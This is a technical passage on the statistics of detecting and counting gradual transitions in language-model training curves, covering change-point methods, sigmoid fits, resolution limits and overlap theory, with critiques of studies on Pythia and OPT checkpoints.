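The step that finds the weights also works for a gradual transition. Because the CUSUM is linear, if every output follows the same sigmoid scaled by its own loading, the resulting matrix still has rank one and yields the loadings. Two transitions with different loadings generally produce a matrix of rank two, whose leading vector mixes them. However, the search for jumps in the combined series fails even for a single gradual transition.

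### How a sigmoid becomes a staircase

CUSUM still detects the change in "Slow", with a maximum of 9.6 at checkpoint 5, next to the true midpoint. Counting the changes is harder. The next table shows where penalised segmentation places change points in each series under three penalties.

| Penalty λ | Sudden | Slow (one transition) | Double (two transitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | after 6 | after 3, 5 and 7 | after 3, 5 and 7 |
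| 0.046 | after 6 | after 4 and 6 | after 4 and 6 |
| 0.15 | after 6 | after 5 | after 5 |

At the usual penalty, the method splits the single slow transition ("Slow") in two, and at the highest penalty it merges the two overlapping transitions ("Double") into one. It finds the same change points for both at every penalty shown, so neither their number nor their positions can distinguish one transition from two. At a penalty of 0.046, for example, it places change points at the two true midpoints of "Double", but it places the same two in "Slow", which has only one transition.

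We can calculate how many steps to expect. Where a curve has slope $f'$, a flat segment $\ell$ checkpoints long leaves a squared error of about $f'^2\ell^3/12$. Error and penalty together then cost $f'^2\ell^2/12+\lambda/\ell$ per checkpoint, which is lowest when $\ell=(6\lambda/f'^2)^{1/3}$. The steps are therefore short where the curve is steep and long where it is nearly flat. Adding them up along a sigmoid of height $a$ and width $w$, measured in checkpoints, gives approximately

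$$\text{number of segments}\approx 1.13\left(\frac{a^2w}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose a run has 154 checkpoints, noise of 0.01 nats, and one transition of half a nat with a width of ten checkpoints. The usual penalty is 0.001, and the formula gives about 15 segments. If the analyst halves the noise by using a larger test set, the penalty falls to a quarter of its value and the number of segments rises to about 24. An analyst who counted every change point as a transition would wrongly conclude that the larger test set had revealed new transitions.

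Checking the detection limits does not reveal this problem, because each step in the staircase can comfortably satisfy them. The limits guarantee that real jumps are found and that noise is not mistaken for jumps, but they don't cover curves that never jump.

### Slopes, correlated noise and the choice of penalty

A piecewise-linear model, in which each segment has its own slope, suits gradual changes better. It can represent an isolated sigmoid as a flat stretch, a slope and another flat stretch. The sigmoid's tangent at its midpoint meets the two flat levels two widths before and after the midpoint, so the two change points give a rough midpoint and width. The analyst then has to count both change points as one transition. If two transitions overlap, the second slope begins before the first has ended, and the number of change points per transition is no longer fixed.

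The number of straight segments also increases as the data improve, because a sigmoid is curved at its shoulders. The squared error of a straight line on a curved stretch grows with the fifth power of the stretch's length, so the number of segments grows as $\lambda^{-1/5}$. Halving the noise increases the number of straight segments by about 32%, compared with 59% for flat segments.

Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is a separate problem, because the theorems of Wang, Yu and Rinaldo and of Verzelen and colleagues assume independent noise. Successive checkpoints of one run share much of their recent training history, so a random excursion in the loss can last for several checkpoints. Suppose the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with each further checkpoint. The variance of a long segment's mean is then three times what it would be under independent noise. If the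 analyst estimates $\sigma^2$ from the differences between neighbours, a common way to exclude slow trends, the estimate is half the true value. The two errors together make the penalty about six times too small, and PELT will report random excursions as changes. Repeating the training run with different random seeds shows how large the excursions are, but measuring the same checkpoint repeatedly does not, because every measurement includes the same excursion.

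No penalty is right for every purpose. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls it a smoothing parameter, and describes an extension of PELT that finds the best segmentation for every penalty in a chosen range. Comparing these segmentations is a useful check on whether a curve has jumps. "Sudden" has one change point for all penalties from 0.015 to 2.4, a factor of 160. "Slow" has one only between 0.11 and 0.91, a factor of eight, and the number keeps rising as the penalty falls below 0.11. A count that changes steadily with the penalty suggests that the curve has no jumps.

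In short series, the rules for segments can determine much of the result. With $n$ checkpoints, a minimum segment length of $m$ allows at most $n/m-1$ change points and none within $m$ checkpoints of either end. The theorems on detection limits are about long series, so they are only a rough guide for twenty checkpoints.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats a training run as being in one of a fixed number of discrete states at each checkpoint. Each state has its own distribution of measurements and its own probabilities of moving to each other state. Unlike a segment, a state can recur, and several training runs can pass through the same one. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks repeatedly with different random seeds on grokking tasks, image classification and masked language modelling (predicting blanked-out words).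 They recorded metrics such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights throughout training and fitted a hidden Markov model to these sequences.

The model assigns every checkpoint to a state, even if training has no distinct states. If a weight norm rises steadily, a model with four states will tend to divide the rise into four bands, and the boundaries between them will look like transitions. When transitions overlap, a state describes a mixture, such as one change nearly complete and another half complete, so it may not correspond to either change.

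Comparing seeds is more informative. Hu and colleagues identified "detour" states, which slow convergence and occur in only some runs. If all runs followed the same smooth curve at different speeds, dividing that curve into bands would give every run the same states. Detours are therefore evidence that runs take different routes, but not that those routes consist of discrete steps.

### PELT on 19 Pythia checkpoints

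Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, applied PELT to a curve-fit measurement from two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At each layer, Rahbar trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a grammatical or semantic property from the model's internal activations. He then fitted a sigmoid to the probe's accuracy as a function of layer depth. The Ignition Index is the steepness of this sigmoid, capped at 300. It measures how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. Rahbar hypothesized in advance that the index would jump during training when induction heads form.

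The series has 19 checkpoints: step 0, doubling steps from 1 to 512 and from 1,000 to 64,000, and step 143,000. The minimum segment length was three checkpoints. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT placed a change point at step 256, well before induction heads form at around step 2,000. The mean index rose 67%, from 39.57 before the change point to 66.02 after it. PELT found no change point in the larger model.

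The increase depends on one value, a peak in the index near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of fitting a sigmoid to noisy accuracies. If the later segment includes step 256, it has ten checkpoints, and their mean without the peak is about 40, the same as before the change; if it excludes step 256, the mean without the peak is about 37. From step 4,000 onwards the index is mostly between 10 and 30, lower than at the start of training. The series looks more like a brief spike followed by a decline than a lasting increase.

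The reported means also allow a rough comparison with the detection limit. Even if the other values in each segment were identical, the peak alone would give a standard deviation within segments of about 60. A difference of 26 between segments of nine and ten checkpoints then has a CUSUM of just under 1, which is ordinary for pure noise. PELT may still report such a change if the penalty is low or the cost function measures something other than the mean, but Rahbar states neither the penalty nor the cost function. The larger model makes the result harder to interpret, because PELT reported no change there even though the index was between 100 and 291 at four successive checkpoints and near zero from step 4,000.

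Even with a perfect measurement, this design could have resolved very little. It allows at most five change points, which must be at least three checkpoints apart. Because the checkpoints follow a doubling schedule, PELT could not have reported two changes separated by less than a factor of about eight in training steps. Changes at steps 256 and 2,000 are just far enough apart. The last permitted change point is at step 32,000, so PELT could not have reported any changes in the remaining training, which is more than three quarters of the run.

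### Grammatical preferences in an OPT model

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, asked when a language model begins to prefer grammatical sentences. They trained a 12-layer model with Meta's open OPT architecture on 100 million words. They tested its checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 classes of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a grammatical rule. For each class, they measured the gap in log perplexity (the average loss per token) between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The checkpoints run to step 30,800 and are closer together early in training.

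In 34 classes, the model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late in training. In nine, it preferred them only late in training. In the remaining 24, including several that test which parts of a sentence a question can ask about, it had the wrong preference on average in both periods. The researchers estimated one change point per class with CUSUM and another with *ruptures*, a Python library for change-point detection.

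| Preference for grammatical sentences | Classes | Mean change point, CUSUM (step) | Mean change point, ruptures (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Correct late only | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the nine late classes, the two methods disagree by more than 13,000 steps on nearly the same data. Manna and colleagues prefer CUSUM because it separates the three groups more clearly, but their version omits the square-root weighting and takes the largest plain difference between the two means. In a series of 50 checkpoints of pure noise, the standard deviation of that difference is about 3.6 times as large at the first position as in the middle, so the maximum tends to fall near an end. They excluded a small fraction of checkpoints at the edges, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

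As expected, 18 of the 24 classes with the wrong preference have a CUSUM change point at or before step 2,300, and three have one at or after step 24,000. The other three have change points between steps 7,650 and 24,000. The group's mean of 5,542 falls in a gap where no class changed, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that grammatical structure forms in a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000.

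The results from *ruptures* do fall closer to that period, but they take only five values across all 67 classes: steps 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. By default the library considers only every fifth position as a possible change point, which would produce such a grid, though the paper doesn't report the setting. Classes with the same change point may therefore have changed at different times. The norms of the attention matrices in different layers begin to diverge around steps 4,000 to 6,000, which is better evidence for the critical phase.

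The difference between the groups also follows partly from how Manna and colleagues define them. The late classes are those whose gap changes sign between the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints, so a later change point in those classes is not an independent finding. The time scale is also unusual, because the listed settings raise the learning rate over the first 32,000 steps. That is longer than the whole run, so the learning rate would have been increasing throughout.

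If the researchers had used the weighted statistic and compared several seeds, this design could have shown whether a preference changed and roughly when, but it could not have counted transitions. A CUSUM curve always has a maximum, so the method assigns one change point to every class, whether its preference drifted steadily, changed twice or never changed.

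## How close can two sigmoid transitions be before a fit cannot separate them?

Penalised segmentation placed the same change points in "Slow", which has one transition, and "Double", which has two. A sigmoid fit assumes a shape for each transition, so it can in principle tell the two series apart. The required distance between midpoints depends on the transition widths, the noise, and whether the assumed shape is correct.

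### Fitting the curve

For a single curve, each transition's loading is a single number, its height. A fit with $K$ sigmoids has $3K+1$ unknowns: $K$ midpoints, $K$ widths, $K$ heights and one baseline. Nonlinear least squares searches for the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between the fitted curve and the measurements. A typical procedure has four steps.

1. Smooth the curve and compute its slope between neighbouring checkpoints. Each peak in the slope suggests a midpoint. An isolated sigmoid's peak is 3.5 widths across at half its height, which gives a starting value for the width.
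2. Hold the midpoints and widths fixed, and find the baseline and heights by ordinary linear regression.
3. Adjust the midpoints and widths with an algorithm such as Levenberg–Marquardt, which repeatedly replaces the curve with a linear approximation. Redo the regression after each adjustment.
4. Repeat from other starting values and keep the best result, since the algorithm can stop at a poor local minimum.

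The fit also needs constraints. If a sigmoid is much narrower than the gap between checkpoints, many widths fit equally well, so the analyst sets a minimum width. A very wide sigmoid can look like a steady drift, so the analyst also sets a maximum. Two sigmoids with nearly equal midpoints can be fitted with very large heights of opposite sign that almost cancel. Requiring all heights to have the same sign prevents this, but is wrong if the loss actually rises during a transition.

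Researchers used this method on other data before applying it to neural networks. Meyer, Yung and Ausubel's Loglet Lab software uses it to split growth curves, such as the spread of a technology, into a sum of logistic pulses.

### Two peaks in the slope

The simplest test for two transitions is to look for two peaks in the slope. Differentiating a sigmoid of height 1 gives a bell-shaped kernel,

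$$g_w(t)=\frac{1}{4w}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{t}{2w}\right),$$

so the slope of the whole curve is a series of spikes, one at each midpoint, that the kernel has blurred.

Take two equal sigmoids of width $w$ whose midpoints are a distance $d$ apart. Halfway between them the slope has either a peak or a dip. It has a dip if both kernels curve upwards at that point, which they do beyond their inflection points. The second derivative of $\mathrm{sech}^2 x$ is $\mathrm{sech}^2x\,(4-6\,\mathrm{sech}^2x)$, which is zero when $\cosh^2x=3/2$, or equivalently $\cosh 2x=2$. Since $x=d/4w$ at the halfway point, two peaks appear only if

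$$d>2\ln(2+\sqrt3)\,w\approx2.63\,w.$$

Just above this distance, the dip between the peaks is too shallow to see in noisy data. It is about 2% of the peak height at $3w$ and 22% at $4w$. Unequal transitions have to be further apart to produce two peaks. If one is a quarter of the height of the other, the smaller one produces its own peak only beyond $4.6w$. At shorter distances it is at most a shoulder on the larger peak.

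The midpoints in "Double" are two widths apart. The slopes of "Double" and "Slow" each have a single peak, so looking at the slope does not distinguish this pair either.

### Undoing the blur

An analyst might try to remove the blur and recover the spikes without assuming how many there are. This is called deconvolution. The Fourier transform describes the slope as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the kernel multiplies the wave of angular frequency $\omega$ by

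$$G(\omega)=\frac{\pi w\omega}{\sinh(\pi w\omega)}.$$

Deconvolution divides by $G(\omega)$, which amplifies the noise at that frequency by $1/G(\omega)$. A wave of period $P$ has $\omega=2\pi/P$.

| Period of the detail | Share that survives the blur | Noise amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.27w | 18% | 5.7 |
| 2.63w | 0.83% | 120 |
| 1.32w | 0.0009% | 108,000 |

For a period of $2.63w$, $\pi w\omega$ is 7.49 and $\sinh(7.49)$ is about 899, so the amplification is 899/7.49, or 120. Halving the period doubles $\pi w\omega$ and roughly squares the exponential in the sinh, so the amplification rises by a factor of 900. These figures assume noise in the slope. If the noise is in the measured curve, taking the slope also amplifies each frequency in proportion to $\omega$, so halving the period raises the amplification 1,800-fold.

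Saving more checkpoints does not recover the detail lost to the blur. With checkpoints one width $w$ apart, the shortest period the data can represent is $2w$, and the blur reduces a wave with that period to 0.1% of its original amplitude. More closely spaced checkpoints mainly help by letting the fit average out noise, provided the noise in neighbouring checkpoints is independent.

### How far a fit can go below 2.63 widths

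A fit with two sigmoids avoids most of this amplification because it doesn't have to recover fine detail. It only has to decide whether the slow waves, which survive the blur, come from one spike or two. For two equal transitions with a total height of 1, writing $x$ for time measured in widths from the halfway point,

$$\tfrac12\sigma\!\left(x+\tfrac{d}{2w}\right)+\tfrac12\sigma\!\left(x-\tfrac{d}{2w}\right)\approx\sigma(x)+\frac{d^2}{8w^2}\,\sigma''(x).$$

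The largest value of $|\sigma''|$ is 0.096, so at $d=w$ the pair differs from one sigmoid of the same width by at most 1.2% of the total height. If the width is unknown, the fit can use a slightly wider single sigmoid, which differs from the pair by only about 0.2%, as in the earlier example with midpoints at steps 3,000 and 3,200.

Let $\Delta$ be the square root of the summed squared differences between two curves over all checkpoints, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normal and independent, even the best rule for choosing between two known curves is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of at most 5% therefore requires $\Delta$ to be at least 3.3. The next table gives the ratio of total height to noise at which $\Delta$ between the pair and the closest single sigmoid reaches 3.3, assuming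 ten checkpoints per width and long flat stretches on both sides.

| Distance between midpoints | Ratio needed, width known | Ratio needed, width unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5w | 180 | 1,000 |
| w | 46 | 250 |
| 2w | 12 | 56 |
| 3w | 6 | 23 |

The required ratio falls steadily as the distance between the transitions grows, with no abrupt change at $2.63w$. Halving a small distance multiplies the ratio by about four, and using four times as many checkpoints halves it.

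"Double" has only one checkpoint per width, so the ratio at $2w$ rises from 56 to about 180. The series falls by one nat in total, so an analyst would need noise below about 0.006 nats, rather than the assumed 0.1 nats, to distinguish it from a single transition.

In Pythia, a transition with a width of 10,000 steps has ten regular checkpoints per width. Suppose two such transitions lower the loss by 0.1 nats in total and the noise is 0.01 nats. The ratio of the loss drop to the noise is then 10. Separating transitions with midpoints $3w$ apart, here 30,000 steps, requires a ratio of 23, so a fit could fail to separate these two even at that distance. Averaging several training runs reduces the noise, but it also broadens the transitions if their midpoints differ between runs.

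### Why the usual tests for the number of transitions fail

Adding a sigmoid always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters. The likelihood-ratio test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. For normal noise with known variance, twice the gain equals the fall in the sum of squared errors divided by that variance.

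The chi-squared distribution applies only if the simpler model corresponds to one well-defined point in the larger one, but a single sigmoid corresponds to many points in the two-sigmoid model. A second sigmoid of height zero can have any midpoint and width without changing the curve. If the two sigmoids coincide, only the sum of their heights affects the curve. In both cases the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, is singular. When the data contain only one transition, fitting a second sigmoid can search all midpoints and widths for the best match to the noise, and the resulting improvement in fit does not follow a chi-squared distribution.

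A neural network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and time as its only input is a sum of sigmoids, so research on choosing the size of such networks applies directly. *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) lists these networks and mixture models among those whose parameters are not identifiable. It cites earlier work showing that fitting such models by maximum likelihood gives a very small error on the data used for fitting and a very large error on new data.

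The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of $\ln n$ for each parameter, where $n$ is the number of measurements. Its standard derivation also assumes a non-singular information matrix. In singular models the effective number of parameters can be smaller than the actual number, in which case BIC penalises extra components too heavily. *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008) still finds theoretical support for using BIC to choose the size of a network, even though the classical theory fails. That result describes what happens as the amount of data grows, but a training run may have only 154 checkpoints.

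Assuming the wrong shape for a transition can mislead a fit more than using the wrong penalty. Suppose a loss falls by one nat in a single transition that follows a cumulative normal curve instead of a logistic one. The best fit with one logistic sigmoid is off by at most about 0.01 nats, which is hard to see by eye. Two logistic sigmoids a little over two widths apart cut that largest error to about a third. With noise of 0.01 nats and ten checkpoints per width, adding the second sigmoid lowers the squared error by nearly 50 times the noise variance. BIC's penalty for the three extra parameters, with 154 checkpoints, is $3\ln154$, or about 15, so BIC selects two transitions when there is only one.

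Now suppose there really are two logistic transitions, one width apart, with the same total height and noise. The true difference between one sigmoid and two adds less than 2 to the gain, so BIC will almost always select a single sigmoid. More data would correct this error but make the first one worse.

### Profiles, simulations and planted transitions

An analyst can report a profile likelihood along with the best fit. To calculate it, the analyst fixes the distance between the midpoints at a series of values, refits everything else each time, and records how much worse the fit becomes. In the example with two logistic transitions one width apart, every distance from zero to about one and a half widths would typically stay within the usual 95% threshold. Because this range includes zero, the data are compatible with a single transition. The threshold is only approximate near zero, where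 the ordinary theory fails.

The parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with simulation. To test one transition against two, the analyst fits one sigmoid and generates several hundred artificial series from it, with noise of the same size and the same correlation between checkpoints as in the real run. Fitting both models to each artificial series shows how much a second sigmoid improves the fit when there is only one transition. If the real improvement is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, one logistic transition with that noise is an unlikely explanation. The test can't distinguish a second transition from a single transition of another shape, such as the cumulative normal curve, which would also fail the test.

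A planted-recovery test checks the whole procedure, including the choice of starting values and of $K$. The analyst adds artificial transitions with known midpoints, widths and heights to a real training trajectory, then runs the procedure without giving it these values. Repeating this with many different distances between the transitions shows how often the procedure finds the right number of added transitions and how large its midpoint errors are. Using a real trajectory includes the correlations and occasional spikes of real training noise.

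If the analyst plants and fits only logistic sigmoids, the success rate will be too high. Planting single transitions with other shapes, such as the cumulative normal curve or a sigmoid in log time, shows how often the procedure splits one transition in two. A claim that two transitions are separate is credible only if the procedure recovers planted pairs the same distance apart and rarely splits planted single transitions.

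### Three or more transitions close together

The problem gets much harder with each additional transition. Consider $n$ transitions with the same width $w$, whose midpoints lie at small offsets $h_j$ from a central time $\tau_0$. Expanding each sigmoid around $\tau_0$ gives

$$y(t)-b=\sum_{p\ge0}\frac{(-1)^pM_p}{p!\,w^p}\,\sigma^{(p)}\!\left(\frac{t-\tau_0}{w}\right),\qquad M_p=\sum_{j=1}^n a_jh_j^p,$$

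where $\sigma^{(p)}$ is the $p$-th derivative of the sigmoid. The curve depends on the transitions only through the moments $M_p$, and higher moments matter less and less as the offsets shrink.

A group of $n-1$ transitions has $2n-2$ adjustable heights and midpoints, enough to match the first $2n-2$ moments of a group of $n$. The two curves then differ only by a term proportional to $(d/w)^{2n-2}$, where $d$ is the spacing. A different group of $n$ transitions can match one more moment, which leaves a difference proportional to $(d/w)^{2n-1}$. These matching groups always exist if all the heights have the same sign.

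Suppose a loss falls by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 nats in three transitions at steps 2,800, 3,000 and 3,200, each with a width of 200 steps. Two transitions of 0.5 nats, at steps 2,859 and 3,141, give the same curve to within about 0.001 nats. When one transition was used to approximate two at this spacing, the difference was 0.012 nats.

Even when the analyst knows that there are two transitions, their heights and midpoints may be uncertain. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (Heinrich and Kahn, 2015) gives a pair of examples that can be restated as transitions. In one, the loss falls by 0.5 nats at step 2,900 and by 0.5 nats at step 3,100. In the other, it falls by 0.8 nats at step 2,950 and by 0.2 nats at step 3,200. If every transition is 200 steps wide, the two curves never differ by more than 0.004 nats, because the midpoints, weighted by height, have the same first two moments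 around step 3,000.

Heinrich and Kahn study finite mixtures, in which each data point is a random draw from one of $m$ overlapping distributions. The slope of a training curve, scaled to unit area, has the form of a mixture density if all transition heights have the same sign, but a training run provides noisy values of the curve instead of random draws. Heinrich and Kahn prove that the worst-case error in the positions and weights of the components shrinks only as $N^{-1/(4m-2)}$, where $N$ is the number of draws. For three components within a distance $\delta$ of each other, reducing the error to $\delta$ takes about $\delta^{-10}$ draws. Telling two such mixtures apart can therefore take ten billion times as many draws if they are ten times closer together.

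This result corrected a widely used 1995 result that gave a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ for any number of components. The 1995 proof did not account for the possibility that several components converge to the same point.

### Resolution limits for point sources

A similar problem in optics is determining how many point sources of light produced a blurred telescope or microscope image. The traditional Rayleigh limit is the separation $\pi/\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the highest frequency the instrument transmits. Like the two-peak rule, it describes what someone can see in the image and ignores the noise. As with sigmoids, only noise sets a strict limit, because noiseless images of one point and of two always differ (*Mathematical Theory of Computational Resolution Limit in Multi-dimensions*, 2021).

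Liu and Zhang (2019), in *A mathematical theory of computational resolution limit in one dimension*, define a limit that does this. It is the smallest separation that guarantees that no smaller number of sources can reproduce the data to within the noise. In *A Theory of Computational Resolution Limit for Line Spectral Estimation* (2020), they derived it for measurements at frequencies up to $\Omega$. Liu, He and Ammari (2022), in *A mathematical theory of resolution limits for super-resolution of positive sources*, then found tighter constants for sources that all have positive heights. With $\eta$ for the largest possible noise at any frequency and $A$ for the smallest height, the limit for counting $n$ positive sources satisfies

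$$\frac{2}{e\,\Omega}\left(\frac{\eta}{A}\right)^{\frac{1}{2n-2}}<D_{\text{count}}\le\frac{2e\pi}{\Omega}\left(\frac{\eta}{A}\right)^{\frac{1}{2n-2}}.$$

The limit for locating the sources has exponent $1/(2n-1)$ and slightly different constants. Both exponents agree with the moment argument. They also agree with the rate for mixtures, because averaging $N$ measurements divides the noise by $\sqrt N$.

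At a fixed separation below the limit that applies when noise is as large as the signal, the required signal-to-noise ratio $A/\eta$ grows exponentially with the number of sources. At a tenth of the Rayleigh limit, each additional source makes the ratio below which counting can fail 5.5 times larger and the ratio that guarantees success about 3,000 times larger. These factors differ so much that the theorems are much more useful for showing how the difficulty grows than for predicting whether a particular fit will work.

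The logistic kernel has no sharp cut-off frequency, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. As a rough guide, the cut-off can be taken as the frequency where $G(\omega)$ falls below the noise level. The corresponding Rayleigh limit is about 1.4 widths with 1% noise and about 1.0 width with 0.1% noise, so reducing the noise tenfold improves the limit only modestly. Liu and Zhang's 2019 analysis uses a band-limited kernel, but they expect it to extend easily to other smooth kernels that are close to zero outside a bounded interval. The logistic kernel fits this description.

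Unknown widths make the task harder still. Wu and Yang (2018) showed in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* that the worst-case error for a mixture of $k$ normal distributions with a common width shrinks as $N^{-1/(4k-2)}$ if the width is known and as $N^{-1/(4k)}$ if it is not. The table shows what these rates imply when the spacing is halved and the relative accuracy stays the same.

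| Components close together | Noise reduction needed, width known | Data needed, width known | Data needed, width unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 64 times | 256 times |
| 3 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 | 128 times | 16,384 times | 65,536 times |

Slightly widening a normal distribution has exactly the same leading-order effect as splitting it into two components, so telling them apart requires information from a higher moment. For logistic transitions, the two effects are nearly but not exactly the same. The small difference keeps the ratios in the "width unknown" column of the earlier table finite at the rate $d^{-2}$, but a fit can use it only if the logistic shape is accurate to a fraction of a percent.

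Wu and Yang also show that the density of the mixture can be estimated with an error of order $N^{-1/2}$, however close the components are. An excellent fit to a training curve is therefore weak evidence for the individual sigmoids in it. The components themselves are easier to estimate when they form well-separated groups. With six components in five such groups, the error in estimating them shrinks as $N^{-1/6}$, the same rate as for two components, instead of $N^{-1/22}$. A fit can therefore be able to separate many transitions in a long run if few of them overlap.

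### What "no method can separate them" means

These limits are minimax results, which means that every method, even the best, has at least a certain error on the configuration where it performs worst. The usual way to prove such a result is to find two different configurations that produce almost the same data, so that no method can give the right answer for both.

For two transitions one width apart, with a height-to-noise ratio of 100, ten checkpoints per width and an unknown width, $\Delta$ is 1.3. If this pair and the closest single sigmoid are equally likely beforehand, any method that has to choose between them will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. More measurements, less noise or additional knowledge can lower this minimum error rate, but better software or a larger computer can't.

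The theorem concerns the worst case, so some configurations may be easier. A method that always reports two transitions is correct whenever there are two, but it can't help an analyst determine whether there are two. Heinrich and Kahn describe a more sensible method, which chooses the smallest number of components that is not clearly insufficient. For any fixed mixture, its error eventually shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, much faster than the minimax rate. But the closer the components are, the more data it takes to reach this fast rate, and an analyst can't tell from the fit alone whether the error is already shrinking at that rate.

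The limit also depends on the type of noise. Liu and Zhang allow any noise below a fixed bound, including noise that happens to make several sources look like fewer. Random noise is rarely so unfavourable, and they note that better limits may then hold with high probability. In a training run, though, a slow fluctuation in the loss can resemble the small difference between one transition and two.

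### What prior knowledge changes

Liu and Zhang say that counting below their limit is impossible "without additional a priori information". For training trajectories, such information could come from other runs, other measurements or a theory of how the network learns, and its usefulness depends on which alternatives it rules out.

Knowing the width makes close pairs much easier to separate, because it rules out a single wider sigmoid as an explanation. For transitions one width apart, it reduces the required height-to-noise ratio from 250 to 46. An analyst could estimate the width from an isolated transition of the same kind, but would have to justify assuming that the widths are equal.

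Liu and colleagues prove that knowing all heights have the same sign leaves the exponents unchanged, and that two sources of the same sign are harder to distinguish from one source than two sources with different phases are. The same is true of transitions. A loss that falls by half a nat and then rises by half a nat one width later has a dip of 0.12 nats, which no single sigmoid can reproduce. Two falls of half a nat, also one width apart, differ from a single fall by at most 0.012 nats.

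Knowing the sign of the spikes helps some algorithms. Total-variation recovery chooses, among all sets of spikes that fit the data, the one with the smallest sum of absolute heights. According to *A characterization of the Non-Degenerate Source Condition in Super-Resolution* (2017), this method needs a minimum separation when the signs are arbitrary, but not when all heights are positive. *Support Recovery for Sparse Deconvolution of Positive Measures* (2015) shows that for $N$ positive spikes a distance $t$ apart, a closely related method finds the right number if the noise is small compared with $t^{2N-1}$. A practical algorithm can therefore work at short distances when the spikes are positive, but the noise still has to be extremely low when $N$ is large.

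Knowing the midpoints and widths helps most in separating close transitions, because only the heights are then unknown and linear regression can estimate them. For two half-nat transitions one width apart, with noise of 0.01 nats and ten checkpoints per width, the standard error of each height is about 0.008 nats. From the same data, an analyst who doesn't know the midpoints and widths can't reliably tell whether there are two transitions. An analyst can learn the midpoints and widths by measuring many outputs that share the transitions but have different loadings.

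## How many transitions fit into one training run before most of them merge?

A sigmoid fit can recover many transitions from a long run if few of them lie close together. The number that lie close together depends on how many transitions there are and how they are spread over the run. Chemists have the same problem in chromatography, which separates a mixture by passing it through a column. The components leave the column at different times, and a detector records a peak as each one leaves. Components that leave at nearly the same time produce one merged peak.

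In 1983, Davis and Giddings worked out how many peaks to expect in a chromatogram from a given number of components. Their statistical overlap theory can also describe training if we replace the detector signal with the slope of the training curve, since each transition produces one peak in the slope.

### Counting the gaps

Suppose $m$ transitions have midpoints scattered at random over a run of length $T$, and two neighbours merge if their midpoints are less than $x_0$ apart. The run then has room for $n=T/x_0$ transitions side by side, and its saturation is $m/n$.

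If the midpoints are scattered at random, the number in a short interval follows a Poisson distribution. An interval of length $x_0$ contains $m/n$ midpoints on average, so it is empty with probability $e^{-m/n}$.

A visible change is a group of one or more merged transitions. Each group has exactly one last member, which is a transition with no other midpoint in the interval $x_0$ after it. The expected number of visible changes is therefore

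$$p=m\,e^{-m/n}.$$

A transition stands alone if the intervals before and after it are both empty, so the expected number of single transitions is

$$s=m\,e^{-2m/n}.$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to $m$ is $(1-m/n)e^{-m/n}$, which is zero at $m=n$, where $p$ reaches its maximum of $n/e$, or about 37% of $n$. The maximum of $s$ is $n/(2e)$, or about 18% of $n$, at $m=n/2$. Beyond $m=n$, an additional transition is more likely to join two groups than to form a new one, so the number of visible changes falls.

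### A run from step 100 to step 100,000

On a natural-log clock, a run from step 100 to step 100,000 has length $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$. Suppose every transition has a width of 0.1 on this clock. Two equal transitions produce separate peaks in the slope only if they are more than 2.63 widths apart, so the minimum separation $x_0$ is 0.263, and $n$, the run's length divided by $x_0$, is about 26. A transition at step 1,000 would merge with any later transition that came before about step 1,300.

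| Transitions | Saturation | Visible changes | Single transitions | Transitions per visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 45 |

With ten transitions, fewer than half stand alone, even though ten would fit easily if they were evenly spaced. With 26, an analyst would see about ten changes, about six of them mixtures. A given transition has a 90% chance of standing alone only if the saturation is at most about 0.05, which in this run means just one or two transitions.

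The numbers in the table are averages. *Evolution of Statistical Models of Overlap*, a mathematical treatment of the chromatography problem, derives the variance of the number of visible peaks. For a saturation near 1 and $n = 26$, its formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6, so one run with 26 transitions could easily show eight changes and another eleven.

The formula also ignores the ends of the run, where a transition has a neighbour on only one side. The exact averages for transitions scattered over a run of this length are 7.1, 10.1 and 3.0 visible changes.

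### What happens in crowded runs

The figure for 100 transitions is also too low because the formula uses a smallest gap of 2.63 widths everywhere, which is the gap for an isolated pair. Davis (1997), in *Justification of probability density function for resolution in statistical models of overlap*, pointed out that in crowded separations, mostly merged groups overlap with one another, rather than individual peaks. Two groups can produce separate maxima even when the last member of one is less than 2.63 widths from the first member of the next. With this correction, the theory correctly predicts the number of visible peaks even when only a fifth of the components are visible.

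When very many sigmoid transitions of equal height overlap, the slope of the training curve behaves like a random Gaussian curve. Rice's formula, a standard result about such curves, gives an average of one peak per $2\pi\sqrt{7/5}$, or 7.4, widths. The run is 69 widths long, so it would show about nine peaks whether it contained 100 transitions or 1,000. The simple formula would give nine peaks for 100 transitions only if the smallest gap were about 1.6 widths instead of 2.63.

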